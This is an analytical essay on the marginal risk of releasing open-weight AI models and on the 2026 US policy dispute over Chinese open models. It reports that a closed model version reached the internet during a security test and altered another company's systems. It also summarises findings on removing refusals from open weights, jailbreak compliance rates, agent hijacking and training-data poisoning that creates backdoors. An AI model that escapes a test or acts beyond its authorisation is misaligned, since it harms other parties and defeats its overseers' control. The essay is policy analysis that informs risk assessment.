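Counting the crimes people commit with a model can exaggerate the effect of its release. Some of them would have committed the same crimes with another tool. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose fraudsters attempt 1,000 impersonations a year with existing tools, and 200 succeed. A new open model raises the success rate from 20% to 22% and attracts another 50 attempts. If all the fraudsters switch to it, they will use it in 231 successful frauds, only 31 more than would have succeeded without its release. These figures are invented. In practice, the number of frauds that would have succeeded without the release is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it.

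In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues added to this comparison by asking what defences already exist, how easily people could strengthen them, and what assumptions the estimate depends on. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available, or to rule out restricting future ones. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

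OpenAI applied a version of the test before it released gpt-oss in 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company delayed the release for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed models, and released it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed. OpenAI had tried to estimate what such versions could do, so their appearance doesn't show that the test failed.

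Özcan and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the "existing models" used for comparison keep changing. If each release adds 5% to the harm already possible, each may look acceptable, but ten in a row add 63% unless defences improve. Each developer can also cite the others' models as a reason for releasing its own. OpenAI set its own standard without external oversight, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable tests.

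#### Style imitation

Another open release probably adds little to the risk of someone imitating a person's style. Closed models produced the best imitations of both Amazon reviewers and literary authors, so an impostor with a target's letters already has tools that work at least as well as the open models researchers have tested.

With open weights, no provider sees an impostor's letters or can refuse to write them, and the makers of detectors can't collect samples from a private model. But older open models already offer both advantages, and they would remain available even if every developer stopped publishing weights. A new release therefore helps an impostor only to the extent that it imitates better than they do. Nobody seems to have measured this improvement for the largest open models of 2026, so it could be greater than the older studies suggest, particularly for long texts.

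The benefits of a new release should also be judged against what people can already use. A novelist who wants help drafting a memoir in her own voice could use a closed model or an older open one. A new open model would write better than the older one, and she wouldn't have to send her letters to a company, as she would with the closed one.

#### Refusals

The availability of closed models matters much less when the task is one they refuse. A closed model may know how to do something harmful, but it normally declines, and the provider can close the account of anyone who gets around its safeguards. The right comparison is with the most capable model that the person can already get to comply:

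added ability = ability of the new model without refusals − ability of the best tool already available for the task

Suppose an existing open model without refusals can complete 38% of a set of hacking tasks, an unreleased model can complete 40%, and a closed model could complete 60% but refuses them all. Publishing the unreleased model would raise the share of tasks people can complete with an open model by 2 percentage points. Publishing an open model as capable as the closed one would raise it by 22, even though a model with that capability already exists.

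Hossain and colleagues removed refusals from every open-weight model they tested, so it is safest to assume that a determined person with the weights can do the same to the next one. The added risk of a release then depends mostly on the model's abilities. A model less capable than existing open models adds little risk, however easily its refusals can be removed, but one more capable than any of them could add a great deal.

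A Chinese model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, may be an example of the second kind. According to the House committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of the danger. A US standards agency also identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, so greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. But the existence of Mythos Preview, a closed model, doesn't prove that everyone already had access to this ability to build exploits.

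### The American dispute of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China reports that within a day it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely followed coding leaderboard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot built K3 partly by distillation, which means training it on Fable's outputs. According to MacCarthy, some officials suggested retaliating against such practices with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

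The industry letter came out eight days after K3. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, pointed out that the letter doesn't mention China. The Hindustan Times counted nearly 150 companies behind it, and a copy from August lists more than 200 signatories. They include DoorDash, which runs many Chinese models, and OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of violating its terms by distilling its models.

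Anthropic didn't sign. Astral Codex Ten quotes the company as supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", and finds this ambiguous. If open models gain dangerous hacking abilities within a year, as the blog says the industry expects, that condition could exclude the most capable future releases from Anthropic's support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a ban and has called unrestricted models a public good, according to the Hindustan Times. He prefers controls on chips, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation. The newspaper objects that these measures favour companies that already have plenty of computing power, including Anthropic. That is a fair reason to question his motives, but the same applies to Nvidia's support for open weights, and it doesn't show whether the tests would work.

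No organisation has openly led a campaign for a ban. Astral Codex Ten found that most AI safety groups were quietly neutral, and that the people in the Trump administration most hostile to open-weight models were worried mainly about China. The administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models, which MacCarthy considers a mistake. He points to Meta's plan to publish the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark. An earlier, closed version had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and he sees no reason to exempt the new version from testing because its weights will be public.

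In the autumn Washington took narrower steps. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. There was also talk of adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had added none in response to distillation. But an order that became public that month banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

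On 20 November the two House committees published the findings of their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the statement announcing them, explains that the committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main proposals among their 12 recommendations:

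- a national programme to build American open-weight models
- a standard for where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials", or list of the AI components in a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the committees also want to stop agencies and grant recipients from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy such models. The national programme would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and government purchases, and would give developers lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren praises this idea but finds the discussion of security risks vague, because a warning that ordinary tests may miss problems could apply to any AI system.

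Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to include audits and broader reporting of safety incidents.

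It is unclear how these bills would treat open weights. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks at the most advanced developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Democrats will control Congress, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Lobbying has already resumed. On 2 December, Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported an appeal from the Business Software Alliance, which says that many industries benefit from the models' lower costs.

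### Chinese origin is a separate question

American arguments about open weights often turn into arguments about China, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. The objections to releasing weights and the objections to Chinese models overlap less than they appear to in the debate.

| Objection | Closed Chinese model | Open Chinese model | Open American model |
|---|---|---|---|
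| Its answers may favour Beijing's positions | Yes | Yes, unless a holder retrains it | Not for this reason |
| Beijing could press the developer to hide harmful behaviour in it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users' data goes to a company under Chinese law | Yes | No, if someone else runs it | No |
| Holders can remove its safeguards | Only as far as the provider allows | Yes | Yes |
| The developer can't recall it | No | Yes | Yes |

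Evidence supports some of the concerns about origin. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation that used common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted that kind of hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness can't be the cause.

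These results matter most to a company that runs a model for the public, since its customers can send prompts but can't change the weights. They matter less for deliberate misuse by someone who has the weights, since that person can remove an American model's refusals too.

Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. This could be an accidental effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. The Manhattan Institute knows of no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. But research by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can create a backdoor, and users can't check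 how a model was trained. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

The House committee mixes the two kinds of objection. Its warning that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model would apply equally to the American open-weight models it wants the government to support. An American programme would address the worries about dependence and Chinese influence, but not the worry about safeguards.

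Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices and reduced innovation in the United States. CNAS wants more evidence about the models' risks and direct action to weaken Chinese AI developers, but not a ban. Just Security proposes joint testing with allied governments to make it harder for Beijing to dismiss any restrictions as protectionism. Its proposed standards would cover both open and closed models, which at least separates a model's behaviour from its country of origin.

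China may impose its own limits on open-weight models. In a speech the day after K3's release, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also warned about AI's advance. The Jamestown Foundation sees signals that China will govern open-weight models in tiers. If it does, the supply of free Chinese models could shrink whatever the United States decides.

### What could each policy do after download?

Most proposals focus on the period before release, when a developer or regulator still has some control. The table compares the main options by how they could affect someone who customises a model later.

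| Option | Main advocates | Possible effect on customisation after download |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release after testing | Özcan and colleagues; MacCarthy favours mandatory tests | Keeps some models out of circulation; no control over the others |
| Export controls | Some US officials; Amodei supports limits on chips | Slows the making of new models; barely affects small fine-tuning jobs |
| Duties on hosts and cloud companies | MacCarthy | Makes banned models harder to find, share and run on rented machines |
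| Safe harbour with scheduled releases | Manhattan Institute | Gives customisers more tested American models to start from |
| No new limits | The letter's signatories, Brookings, Cato | None; other laws still apply to the harm itself |

Özcan and colleagues want release conditions to become stricter as models become more capable. Some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as certain medical databases are now. This is the only option designed to stop a dangerous model from reaching customisers. The tests used to set the conditions would have to include adversarial fine-tuning, because the released version's refusals are a poor guide to what someone with the weights can make it do. Verified users could be bound by contract, but the weights could not be recalled after even a single leak.

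Under a tiered system, the ability to imitate personal style would be a weak reason to withhold a model. Almost any capable language model can learn to do this, so a threshold strict enough to prevent it would end open releases. In the United States, a licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any such system either way.

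Export controls work well on things that somebody can withhold, such as chips or access to a hosted model, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face could still use one of its models when it needed help. Controls on chips could slow Zhipu's next model, and in November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. But no plausible chip rule would affect someone fine-tuning a small model on a laptop.

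MacCarthy would have download sites and cloud companies enforce a ban on models that fail their safety tests. Critics reply that copies spread within minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if governments ban guns, only outlaws will have them, and says that laws against guns and child pornography are worth having even though some people break them. Even if copies still circulated illegally, a ban would make a model less attractive to ordinary companies and harder for criminals to obtain.

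MacCarthy's proposal would have most effect on the largest models, because most people who customise them have to rent machines. Those models are also likely to be the most dangerous. A cloud company would have to know what its customers run, though, so customers would lose some of the privacy that open weights offer. The proposal wouldn't cover small models on home computers or servers in countries that didn't cooperate. MacCarthy hopes that China and the United States could agree on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks, as they already cooperate against online scam centres.

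Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that they threaten the laboratories' own businesses. The plan would increase the number of models that people can customise, and anyone with a copy could still alter it freely. Its safety benefit would come from the evaluations and from attracting users away from untested models.

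The House committees' bill of materials is more modest, but it deals directly with what happens after download. A rule requiring companies to list the models inside their products would have made Anysphere disclose that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which an outside developer instead discovered. Buyers could then check whether a known flaw in the original model affected them. The rule would depend on companies telling the truth, and it would provide no information about models that people alter and use in private.

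Without new limits, society would rely on existing laws and on defenders having the same tools as attackers. The letter's signatories want any protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Private individuals would lose very little protection against imitation under this approach, because fraud is already a crime and none of the alternatives would do much to prevent imitation. The choice is much harder for a model that can build cyber exploits by itself, because waiting for demonstrated harm would mean waiting until after the weights were public, when the developer could no longer take them back.
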